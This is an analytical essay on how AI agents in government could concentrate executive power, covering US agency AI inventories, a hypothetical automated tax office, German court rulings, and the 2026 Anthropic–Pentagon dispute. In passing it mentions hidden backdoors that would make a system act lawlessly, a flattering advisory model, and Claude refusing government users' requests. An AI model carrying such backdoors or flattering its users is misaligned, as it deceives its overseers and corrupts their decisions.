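The first risk is that AI agents will resist unlawful or unpopular orders less than human employees do. Employees who refuse to break the law have legal protection, those who obey may face prosecution under a later president, and many have moral limits of their own. In 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters showed it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters did not act on it. An AI agent has no career or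 conscience that would lead it to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the government to choose systems that obey unless the law requires otherwise.

The second risk is that fewer scandals will come to light. Employees exposed the abuses at the Abu Ghraib prison and leaked the Pentagon Papers, whereas the government would design its AI systems to keep secrets. Automation also reduces the number of people who could report an abuse. Suppose an abuse needs 2,000 employees, each with a 1 in 500 chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (499/500)^2,000, or about 98 percent. If ten engineers can do the same work with AI agents, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Colleagues actually influence each other, and ten engineers might understand the scheme better than 2,000 clerks who each see a fragment of it. The difference is still large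 enough to tempt a government that wants to hide an abuse.

The third risk is speed. Courts can often stop an unlawful policy while officials are still putting it into effect, but if AI agents cancel 10,000 benefits in a minute, judges can only repair the damage. The fourth risk is that when an AI agent breaks into a rival politician's email account, for example, investigators may be unable to prove that it was working for the government.

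Automation could also make some abuses easier to prove. An AI agent needs instructions, which a well-designed system stores, whereas a minister can hint to a human subordinate without leaving a record. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether agents could report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with its subpoenas. These safeguards depend on who controls the records and the agents' design, which by default is the executive. Suppliers may also set their own limits, but a government can try to remove them when it negotiates the purchase.

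### The case for obedience

Tax inspectors and other career officials are not elected, unlike presidents and parliaments. Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why an elected president with full control of the executive branch would be a dictator, as long as the AI stayed within the law. Rozenshtein answered that nobody knows how to build an AI system that reliably follows the law, and that Congress might be unable or unwilling to require one. He also suggested imagining the same power in the hands of the other party. But he admitted that the disagreement depends on one's view of democracy. A perfectly obedient administration is good if the president alone speaks for the nation, but not if the popular will emerges from a balance between the president, Congress and career officials.

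James Rogan, a former American diplomat, takes the first view in the Washington Examiner's *AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state*. He wants Trump to use AI to shrink the bureaucracy and ensure that the remaining officials are loyal. He thinks they owe complete allegiance to both the Constitution and the president. They cannot give it to both if a president orders something unconstitutional, which is when resistance matters most.

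Still, there are good arguments for control. An official who quietly stalls a lawful policy is overruling the voters, who cannot remove that official. Resistance by officials also does not always protect democracy, as the record of Turkey's old military and civilian elites shows. Hungary's new government, surrounded by Fidesz appointees, would have good reason to want an administration that followed its instructions. Schneier and Sanders worry about authoritarians using AI, but they accept that it could also help new leaders quickly carry out what their voters wanted.

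The next government would inherit the same obedient system, so automation alone does not keep an incumbent in office the way a packed electoral commission does. Automation endangers democracy when the incumbent uses it to gain an unfair advantage in the next election, for example by auditing the opposition's donors.

Some critics of the bureaucracy expect automation to have the opposite effect. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) agrees that the bureaucracy is slow and unaccountable but doubts that AI will fix it. This worry is reasonable, because an agency that has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work cannot easily switch off the system that replaced them, even if the president wants it to.

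In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli agrees with Rozenshtein about the concentration of power but not about how it will happen. He expects the greatest change to come from sending information up to the president rather than sending the president's preferences down. He describes a model in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents, perhaps one for each department, with access to classified and public data. The president would consult it as John F. Kennedy consulted his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. DiNapoli considers this inevitable because company executives and the president's subordinates already use AI in their decisions.

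In DiNapoli's version the officials stay and can still refuse an order, but they lose the advantage of knowing more than the president. He thinks the law would constrain such a model only lightly, since most current limits on government AI are executive orders and agency directives that do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and Congress could make funding conditional on keeping records of the president's questions and the model's answers. It is unsettled whether a president may let a model make decisions that the Constitution gives to the president personally. DiNapoli also warns that a model that tends to flatter could create an echo chamber at the top of government, so better information might not give the president more control.

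### What US agencies report using

Federal agencies have to publish an annual inventory of their uses of AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, published the combined inventory for 2025 on April 14, 2026. The inventory lists 3,611 uses, 1,818 of which agencies had deployed or were piloting.

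The growth rate of the total is less certain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 percent, because they use different totals for 2024. Part of the growth also comes from broader reporting rather than new uses. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 mainly because it began including research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

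The inventory cannot be used to test the claims about national security because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and AI in national security systems. Brookings notes that DOGE's uses of AI are also missing.

#### How much the systems decide

Agencies label 445 of the uses "high-impact". OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to all agencies, defines a use as high-impact when the AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these uses, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security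 55.

The figure of 445 probably understates how often AI affects people's rights. If an official makes the final decision, an agency can say that the AI was not a principal basis for it, even if the official nearly always accepts the AI's advice. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not. Brookings found 32 uses that had a similar label in 2024 and lost it in 2025, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. OMB's form has fields for a system's purpose, outputs and supplier, but not for how often officials depart from its recommendations. Readers would need that information to tell whether officials are taking advice from the system or delegating decisions to it.

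The safeguards are also weaker than they look. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risks. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights. Because the memorandum is executive policy rather than a statute, a later president could replace it as easily as it replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration.

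Agencies use some of the deployed tools to apply a president's policies. In the health department, the Administration for Children and Families uses two tools from the software company Palantir to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes a February 2025 guide in which the government told agencies to use AI to sort documents by the administration's priorities. The advocacy group obtained the guide through a records request. In April 2026 Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, suggested using AI to keep government management consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent".

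Ueland's remark comes close to what Rozenshtein predicted, but the tools do much less. They compare documents with published orders, which the agency says reduces the burden on the staff who review the documents. Of the inventory's uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or not yet in operation. None of these sources describes an agency where AI agents follow political leaders' instructions and decide cases without an official.

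### A tax office without caseworkers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has lost many of the workers AI might replace. TIGTA (2026), the agency's inspector general, reports that the IRS workforce had shrunk by 28 percent, even after about 2,000 new hires. About a third of the revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, had left. In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that an "AI boom" would partly make up for the losses.

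*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts 126 AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Some help select taxpayers for audit, but most of the 126 were still in development. Staff cuts had also removed people with the skills to build and run such systems. The IRS's experience shows why a government might try to replace caseworkers with AI, but these limits mean the IRS is still some way from doing so.

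In a hypothetical country with Germany's constitutional tools and a national tax office, a newly elected government replaces most of the office's caseworkers with AI agents. The agents choose whom to audit, calculate what people owe and freeze the bank accounts of those who do not pay. They follow instructions that the finance minister's office maintains. In the first year, refunds arrive faster and voters are pleased. In the second, an aide adds an instruction to prioritize organizations that have foreign donors, incomplete accounts and political activities. The instruction names nobody, and every audit finds a real mistake. By the election campaign, the agents have frozen the bank accounts of two opposition newspapers and a dozen civic groups.

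#### Party bans and eternity clauses

In the first year, a court would have no grounds to ban the party, which promised a modern tax office and delivered one. In the second year, the added sentence might count as conduct by one of the party's followers, but the judges would have to infer a plan to abolish the democratic order from a list of audit priorities. Even if they banned the party, the agents would keep following the same instructions until a new minister changed them.

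An association ban does not apply either, because a government that reorganizes its own tax office does not form a private association. Forfeiture of rights does not fit because it is for people who misuse freedoms such as speech or assembly, and the minister is using the powers of an office.

The eternity clause does not apply because nobody has amended the constitution. The government may not have needed a new statute either, because since 2017 German law has allowed fully automated tax assessments if there is no reason for an official to step in. The clause would matter if the government tried to amend the constitution to stop taxpayers from going to court, but the government has no need to take that risk while every audit finds a genuine error.

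#### Disqualification

Disqualification is more promising because it depends on what a particular person did. If the stored instructions show that the minister told the aide to go after newspapers that criticized the government, a court or parliament can judge that act and hold the minister responsible. As a precedent, the House Judiciary Committee approved an article of impeachment in 1974 that accused Nixon, among other things, of trying to have the tax agency conduct discriminatory audits. Some of the evidence came from Dean, who had delivered the list, and Walters, who had received it.

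AI agents could remove that kind of witness. A 1998 US law makes it a crime for presidents and most cabinet members to ask an IRS employee to audit a particular taxpayer, and requires the employee to report the request to the inspector general. If the minister's office instructs the agents directly, no employee receives a request. The law also covers only requests about particular taxpayers, whereas the aide's sentence describes a category.

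Disqualification is hardest to apply when nobody gave an order. Suppose the government trained the agents on the minister's speeches, which often attack foreign-funded newspapers, and the agents learned to treat such newspapers as a priority. The effect on the election is the same as if the minister had given an order, but there is no record of the minister deciding anything. A court could blame the minister for failing to supervise the system, though few courts would bar a politician from office for that. Disqualification therefore becomes less effective as a government comes closer to Rozenshtein's model of presidential preferences.

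### The German ruling on police data analysis

Taxpayers in the hypothetical country could still go to court over their own rights. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court showed what such a case can achieve when it ruled on software that police use to search and combine the data they hold.

The state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and renamed it hessenDATA. It connected previously separate police databases and could also draw on phone records and data from seized phones. The police were already using the system when the state parliament passed a law specifically for it in 2018. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019 but had not yet applied it. The civil rights organization GFF and several partner groups organized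 a constitutional complaint against Hesse's law.

The judges examined the laws under the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their personal data. Although the police had already collected the data lawfully, the Court held that searching them could do substantial further harm, because combining data can reveal things about a person that no single database contains. The severity of the intrusion depends on how much data and which methods the police may use. The intrusion is worse if the system makes more errors, is more likely to discriminate, or produces links that are hard to retrace.

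Both laws let the police analyze almost unlimited data by almost any method, including self-learning systems. In its summary of the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court warns that the police could create comprehensive profiles "with just one click". Powers this broad are permissible only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty, but the laws allowed analysis as a general precaution against serious crime. The Court struck down that part of Hamburg's law. It let Hesse keep using its version until the end of September 2023 at the latest, but only where there was specific suspicion of a very serious crime and the police explained in writing why each analysis was necessary.

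#### What it would do for the tax office

The ruling avoids several of the problems that make party bans ineffective against incumbents. Affected people can bring a complaint without waiting for the government or a parliamentary majority. A complaint needs the votes of five of the eight judges, one fewer than a ban. Complainants do not have to prove that anyone intends to harm democracy, because the Court looks at what the law allows. The two states could not defend their laws by saying that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. The judges could therefore act before anyone had abused the power.

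The Court also held that parliament itself must set the basic limits on data and methods. The administration may fill in the details, but it must document and publish its rules. If a court applied the same principle to the tax office, the government could no longer change the agents' priorities in a private file. It would need a statute, which judges could review. Newspapers could also read the sentence about foreign donors before the agents acted on it.

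But the protection has gaps. The judgment made the police follow stricter rules without stopping them from using the software. The Court did not examine whether the safeguards for self-learning systems were adequate, because the complainants had not argued that point sufficiently. It also left alone the power to analyze data to avert a danger, which accounted for about 2,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that his state would write a legal basis for its own analysis system, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports.

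A tax office would probably face a lower standard than the police. Judges might consider the intrusion less serious because the office would be using tax data to collect taxes, which is why it gathered the data. The newspapers might do better to argue that the audits violate press freedom or equal treatment, but they would have to show that the agents singled them out.

Court review is also slow. Hesse passed its law in June 2018, and the judgment came more than four and a half years later. A government that automated its tax office when it took power could fight the next election before the Court ruled. A court can issue temporary orders, but only if someone notices the pattern and can show that the harm is urgent.

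#### Militant democracy or a substitute

The 2023 ruling is not militant democracy under van Lit's definition, because the judges limited police power and did not take away anyone's political rights. A court could reach the same result in a country that had no party bans and where Loewenstein's ideas were unknown.

Rights review is better described as a partial substitute, because it protects people from particular uses of power without assessing how much power one office has accumulated. Suppose the tax agents treated everyone equally, used only lawful data and published all their rules. No taxpayer would have good grounds for complaint, but the minister would still have removed the caseworkers who might have refused the next instruction.

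Parliament could replace some of what the caseworkers provided by requiring a named official to approve every change to the agents' instructions and send a copy to an inspector whom the opposition helps to choose. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI and a rule that Congress must authorize the most capable systems before agencies use them. He acknowledges that presidents can veto limits on their own power, inspectors can fall under the influence of the agencies they watch, and an official who has to approve thousands of machine decisions may approve them all. In a parliamentary system, the majority that would have to pass such limits usually supports the minister, so these limits are most likely to pass before any government relies on the agents.

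## Government purchasing of AI and the power it shifts

Few governments build their own AI systems, so the finance minister in the hypothetical country would probably have to buy the tax agents. Procurement includes the conditions that buyer and supplier set for each other as well as the purchase, and it can shift power to either side. A government can use a contract to decide how a system behaves, without the public process that a regulation would need, and it can punish a supplier that refuses. A supplier can set limits on use that no legislature voted for, and it can become too costly to replace. Most of this happened in 2026 in a dispute between Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

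### From specification to dependence

| Stage | What happens | Who can usually see it | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agency decides what the system must do and which uses the contract will allow | Officials and bidders, and the public if the agency publishes the terms | Potential bidders |
| Award | The agency picks a supplier | The public sees the name and price, but seldom the whole contract | Losing bidders |
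| Integration | Staff connect the system to data and decisions | The agency's technicians and its contractors | People whose data the agency uses, if they find out |
| Renewal | Buyer and supplier renegotiate | The two parties | Rivals, if the agency reopens the competition |
| Dependence | The cost of leaving rises | Auditors, if they look | Nobody directly, because there is no decision to contest |

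American agencies normally have to publish proposed regulations and consider comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to contracts. A separate law requires agencies to seek comment on purchasing policies that significantly affect outsiders, though officials can waive this requirement when they consider the matter urgent. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not hold the military to stricter limits than the law does. Companies that objected could decline to bid or protest before bidding closed, but citizens could do little more than write to Congress.

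A government can also sign a contract for software before the law allows its use. In March 2025 the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg signed a five-year contract worth about €25 million for Palantir's police software, although the state had no law that allowed the police to use it. The state parliament passed one later that year. Because the contract was already signed, refusing would have meant paying for software the police could not use.

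When contractors integrate AI into their platforms, the terms governing its use can end up in agreements that don't include the government. The Pentagon used Claude through other contractors' platforms, and those contractors had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Some limits on what soldiers could do with Claude therefore depended on agreements between Anthropic and the contractors.

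Once an agency has bought an AI system, its dependence on the supplier grows without any further decision, because switching becomes more expensive as staff learn the system and connect more files to it. If switching would cost $30 million and the next contract runs for three years, the supplier can charge almost $10 million a year more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by leaving. The supplier can use the same advantage to insist on its terms of use. The advantage shrinks or reverses if the supplier needs the government's business more than the government needs the product.

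### The dispute over Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for these customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike on its own.

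In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

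On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a "supply chain risk" and cutting it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off or suspended access to Claude, without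 any new law, regulation or hearing.

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings threatened far more money than the lost contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records evidence from Anthropic that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In court, government lawyers defended a much narrower restriction than Hegseth had announced. They said the designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude in other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

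#### Two courts, two answers

On March 3 Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two statutes. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert sensitive military systems. The other, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology that agencies buy. Challenges under the 2018 law can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

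On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misused the 2010 statute. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see what users asked it, and the government backed away from the claim. On March 4, after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin doubted that he would have written this to a suspected saboteur.

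On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the exclusion. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his answer on free speech. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon acted because of the refused contract term rather than Anthropic's advocacy, since it had tolerated that advocacy for years and had signed the 2025 agreement despite it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion.

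The wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement, since it is harder to call an American supplier an adversary than to call it "any person". But the judges also read similar evidence differently. In California the government repeatedly cited requests that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked another contractor about the overseas operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin thought such incidents proved little, but Katsas thought they were good reasons for doubt. Judges usually let the executive act on doubts about national security.

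On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for other contractors.

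### A check on the executive or a veto over it

Anthropic's supporters can present the company as a check on the executive. Mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers would help an incumbent who wanted to keep power, because both reduce the number of people who could refuse an order. If the law had gaps here, as Amodei argued, Anthropic's usage policy was one of the few things that filled them. Rozenshtein, a group of former judges, and some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company.

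Anthropic's usage policy was a weak check, though, because the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see whether the military was complying. The policy also mattered only until another company was willing to sell without it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that the Pentagon's later deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

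Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and a serious democratic argument supports his complaint. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do. Amodei was not elected, and when his company forbids some lawful uses, it adds a rule that voters cannot repeal. The argument applies whether or not the rule is a good one. If another supplier refused to let a new government use its model to audit large companies or enforce environmental law, many people who applauded Anthropic would want the government to win.

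"Veto" is still the wrong word for a supplier that offers to help its customer leave. It would fit better if only one company could do the work, or if the limits were hidden in the model. A buyer can read and negotiate a contract clause, but may discover restrictions that come from training only when the model refuses a task. Katsas was right to treat restrictions from training as a different problem, although the evidence in California suggested that the Pentagon could test for them.

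An "any lawful use" clause moves power from the supplier to the executive, and Congress gains only if it has already written a clear rule. In a classified program, the executive's own lawyers mostly decide what is lawful. People who fear surveillance can rarely get a court to rule on it, because the Supreme Court held in 2013 that they must show that the harm to them is "certainly impending".

The government's refusal to buy from a company whose terms it disliked was the easiest part of its position to defend. Lin agreed that it could choose any vendor it wanted, and Anthropic's lawyer made the same point on appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The order that other companies cut their ties is much harder to defend, because a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic poses no obvious risk to a military network.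 A government that can threaten a supplier's business with private customers can pressure it into doing things no law requires, and other suppliers have probably noticed that they could lose customers by refusing. For anyone worried about executive aggrandizement, this threat matters more than who was right about Claude's reliability.

### When the buyer cannot leave

The Pentagon moved away from Claude, though more slowly than Hegseth had planned. In early March it gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. After that period ended in early September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* on September 11 that classified workloads were still being moved. A month later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that the military had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's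 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir supplies software through which the military used Claude, so Sankar had an interest in making the change look easy. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

If Sankar is right, a government can replace an AI model more easily than the platform that connects the model to its data. The government would then depend mainly on companies like Palantir, which attracted much less attention in the dispute.

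Britain's state-owned Post Office fared far worse with a single supplier. Since about 2000 its branches have kept their accounts on Horizon, a system from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Horizon often showed money missing, and between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, in cases that relied on its data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely.

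By then the Post Office had tried to replace Horizon with a system from IBM and given up. It later spent £31 million trying to move Horizon to Amazon's servers, and abandoned that too. In 2024 Parliament quashed many of the convictions by statute, and Fujitsu promised to stop bidding for new government work while a public inquiry continued. But the Post Office had to keep extending Fujitsu's contract, because its branches could not open without Horizon.

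For nearly twenty years, ministers, judges and the accused had to rely on the supplier's own account of the Post Office's Horizon system. Horizon is not an AI system, and no government used it to stay in power. But an AI system that chooses whom to audit would be harder to examine than Horizon, and a government that liked its choices would have less reason than the Post Office to look for a replacement.

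### Checks that reach a purchase

Control of spending may be the strongest check, because agencies cannot lawfully buy anything without money from the legislature. Congress can also prohibit specific purchases, as it did in 2018 when it barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. But a budget seldom names a particular AI system, and legislators from the president's party may not ask what a general technology fund is paying for. Spending conditions are also less effective if the executive redirects money without permission, as the Trump administration has done.

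GAO and the inspectors general can read contracts that the public cannot, and they could find out whether an agency tested a system or whether the agency could still do its work if the supplier left. But they usually report after the agency has spent the money, and they cannot cancel a contract.

GAO also decides bid protests, in which a company argues that an agency broke the rules of a competition. It must rule within 100 days, which is fast by legal standards. But only a company with a direct economic interest may protest, and a company willing to accept an "any lawful use" clause has no reason to complain that the clause gives the government too much power. Bid protests therefore protect suppliers from unfair treatment but do little for citizens. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was also a type of prototype deal that is exempt from most procurement rules and that GAO reviews only on narrow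 grounds.

The courts reviewed the dispute, but slowly. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict. By the time it ruled in September, the 180 days for removing Claude had passed, so a win for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the disruption. The case concerned the surveillance of Americans, but no one the military might watch was a party to it.

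Disclosure rules are weakest for the highest-stakes uses of AI. The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified material and confidential business information, and the government's inventory of its AI uses leaves out the Pentagon. The public knows about the draft clauses and the emails between Michael and Amodei largely because Anthropic sued and both sides had to file evidence. If Anthropic had given in on February 27, most of this would probably have stayed secret, because suppliers who accept the government's terms seldom leave a court record.

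None of these checks is a tool of militant democracy. Like the German ruling on police software, they restrict nobody's political rights and require no proof that anyone wants to abolish democracy. The exclusion of Anthropic was the part of the dispute that most resembled a militant measure. As with a German association ban, a minister acted first and left the organization to sue, but here the incumbent government used the power against a company that had refused its demands.

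### Conditions a legislature could attach

Congress could itself decide which uses of AI to prohibit by writing the prohibitions into the law that pays for the systems. If it banned AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would apply to every supplier, and neither Amodei nor Hegseth would decide. If it chose to allow such surveillance, voters would at least know who was responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question how far Congress can limit the executive's AI by placing conditions on purchases. A president would probably object that some conditions interfere with the command of the armed forces.

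They also ask whether Congress should approve individual systems for particular functions. That requirement would stop an agency from buying software to sort documents and later using it to choose whom to investigate. But Congress could hardly vote separately on each of the 445 uses that agencies label high-impact. It could require approval only for systems that select people for surveillance, prosecution or attack, and let agencies buy the rest under general rules.

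The terms of use should be public, and any classified part should go to a committee on which the opposition has seats. The committee would also need to know whether the system obeys those terms. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about hidden "backdoors" that would make a system act lawlessly in certain circumstances. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before use, without Anthropic's supervision. A legislature could require an independent tester to send its results to both the committee and the agency. Testing can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, so records of what the system does in use would still be necessary.

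To limit dependence, a contract could give the agency ownership of its data and every stored instruction, in a form another supplier's system can read. The agency could also give a small part of the work to a second supplier. Running two systems costs more, but it strengthens the agency's bargaining position. In the earlier example, if these steps cut the cost of switching from $30 million to $6 million, the most the supplier could overcharge would fall from about $10 million a year to $2 million.

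Suppliers also need protection, or they will be afraid to report an unlawful request. The 2018 law requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but it lets the secretary delay both for urgent national security reasons. Congress could make an urgent exclusion lapse after 30 days unless a court extends it, and state that no exclusion covers a contractor's private business.

A president can veto all of this, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Spending bills give Congress a better chance than most legislation because the government needs new ones every year, so a majority that opposes the president can try again each year. But conditions in an annual spending law usually expire with it, and a later majority that trusts the president can leave them out.

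## Whether militant democracy's tools can be used against AI companies

Conditions on government purchasing bind an AI company only when the government is its customer, but a company can also gain power through private customers. Most of militant democracy's tools do not apply to a company, because it holds no office, seeks no votes and cannot amend a constitution. Two German tools are harder to rule out. The interior minister can ban a commercial company under association law. Article 18, on the forfeiture of rights, also covers the abuse of property rights and press freedom, and the statute on the Constitutional Court lets the Court dissolve a company that forfeits its rights. The Court has never ordered a forfeiture, so only the association ban has a record of use.

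### Platforms compared with parties

Scholars first extended the doctrine to technology companies in debates about social media. Huq (2023), in *Militant Democracy Comes to the Metaverse?*, compares platforms such as Facebook with the extreme parties of postwar Europe. Parties and platforms are both private bodies, but democracies need parties and have come to need platforms because so much public debate takes place on them. Either may also damage democracy. Governments face the same dilemma with both, because democracies normally leave parties and the press alone, and a government that regulates them aggressively may be protecting itself.

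Huq draws only modest lessons from the postwar debate, because parties and platforms differ too much for governments to copy the old measures. According to *Democratic Self-Defense* (Haupt 2025), Huq observes that European states moved over time toward narrow, temporary restrictions that target individuals rather than whole categories. He also criticizes American free speech law, which generally forbids the government to favor one viewpoint over another and so prevents it from treating anti-democratic speech differently. Militant democracy, he writes, "at least perceives the problem". He is less favorable in an interview, *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding* (Gultasli 2026), where he says the doctrine has had "more misfires than successes" in Europe and warns against importing it wholesale.

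The comparison with parties is weakest on the remedy. When a court bans a party, its supporters can vote for another, but a state that shuts down a platform cuts off all its users, most of whom threaten nobody. An AI company is even less like a party, since many of its customers want help with accounts or computer code. But Huq's description of a private body that democracy needs fits some AI companies better than it fits Facebook. A government can function without a social network, but one that uses AI agents to collect taxes could not easily do so without their supplier.

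Haupt adds that the danger may come from a platform's users, in which case the state can enlist the platform against them. Germany did this in 2017 with a law that required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. A company that polices speech for the state may remove too much, and in many countries constitutional rights do not protect people from companies. Haupt would therefore combine militant democracy with "horizontal effect", the doctrine that constitutional rights also apply between private parties.

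German courts have already applied horizontal effect to Facebook. In 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered it to restore the page of a small far-right party, Der Dritte Weg, until after the European election. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook could prohibit more speech than the criminal law does, because the company has rights of its own. But Facebook could not remove posts arbitrarily or discriminate between political opinions, and it had to hear users before suspending their accounts. The judges gave weight to Facebook's market share and its more than 30 million German users, who could not switch networks without losing contacts. Similar reasoning could stop a dominant AI company from serving one party's campaign while refusing its rivals.

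Netanel, in *Applying Militant Democracy*, is more optimistic about the doctrine than Huq. He concedes that social media threaten democracy more diffusely than extremist movements do, but thinks militant democracy still justifies duties for platforms. His model is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires large platforms to remove illegal anti-democratic speech, assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, and respect users' rights while doing so. He would also have platforms give prominence to trustworthy information.

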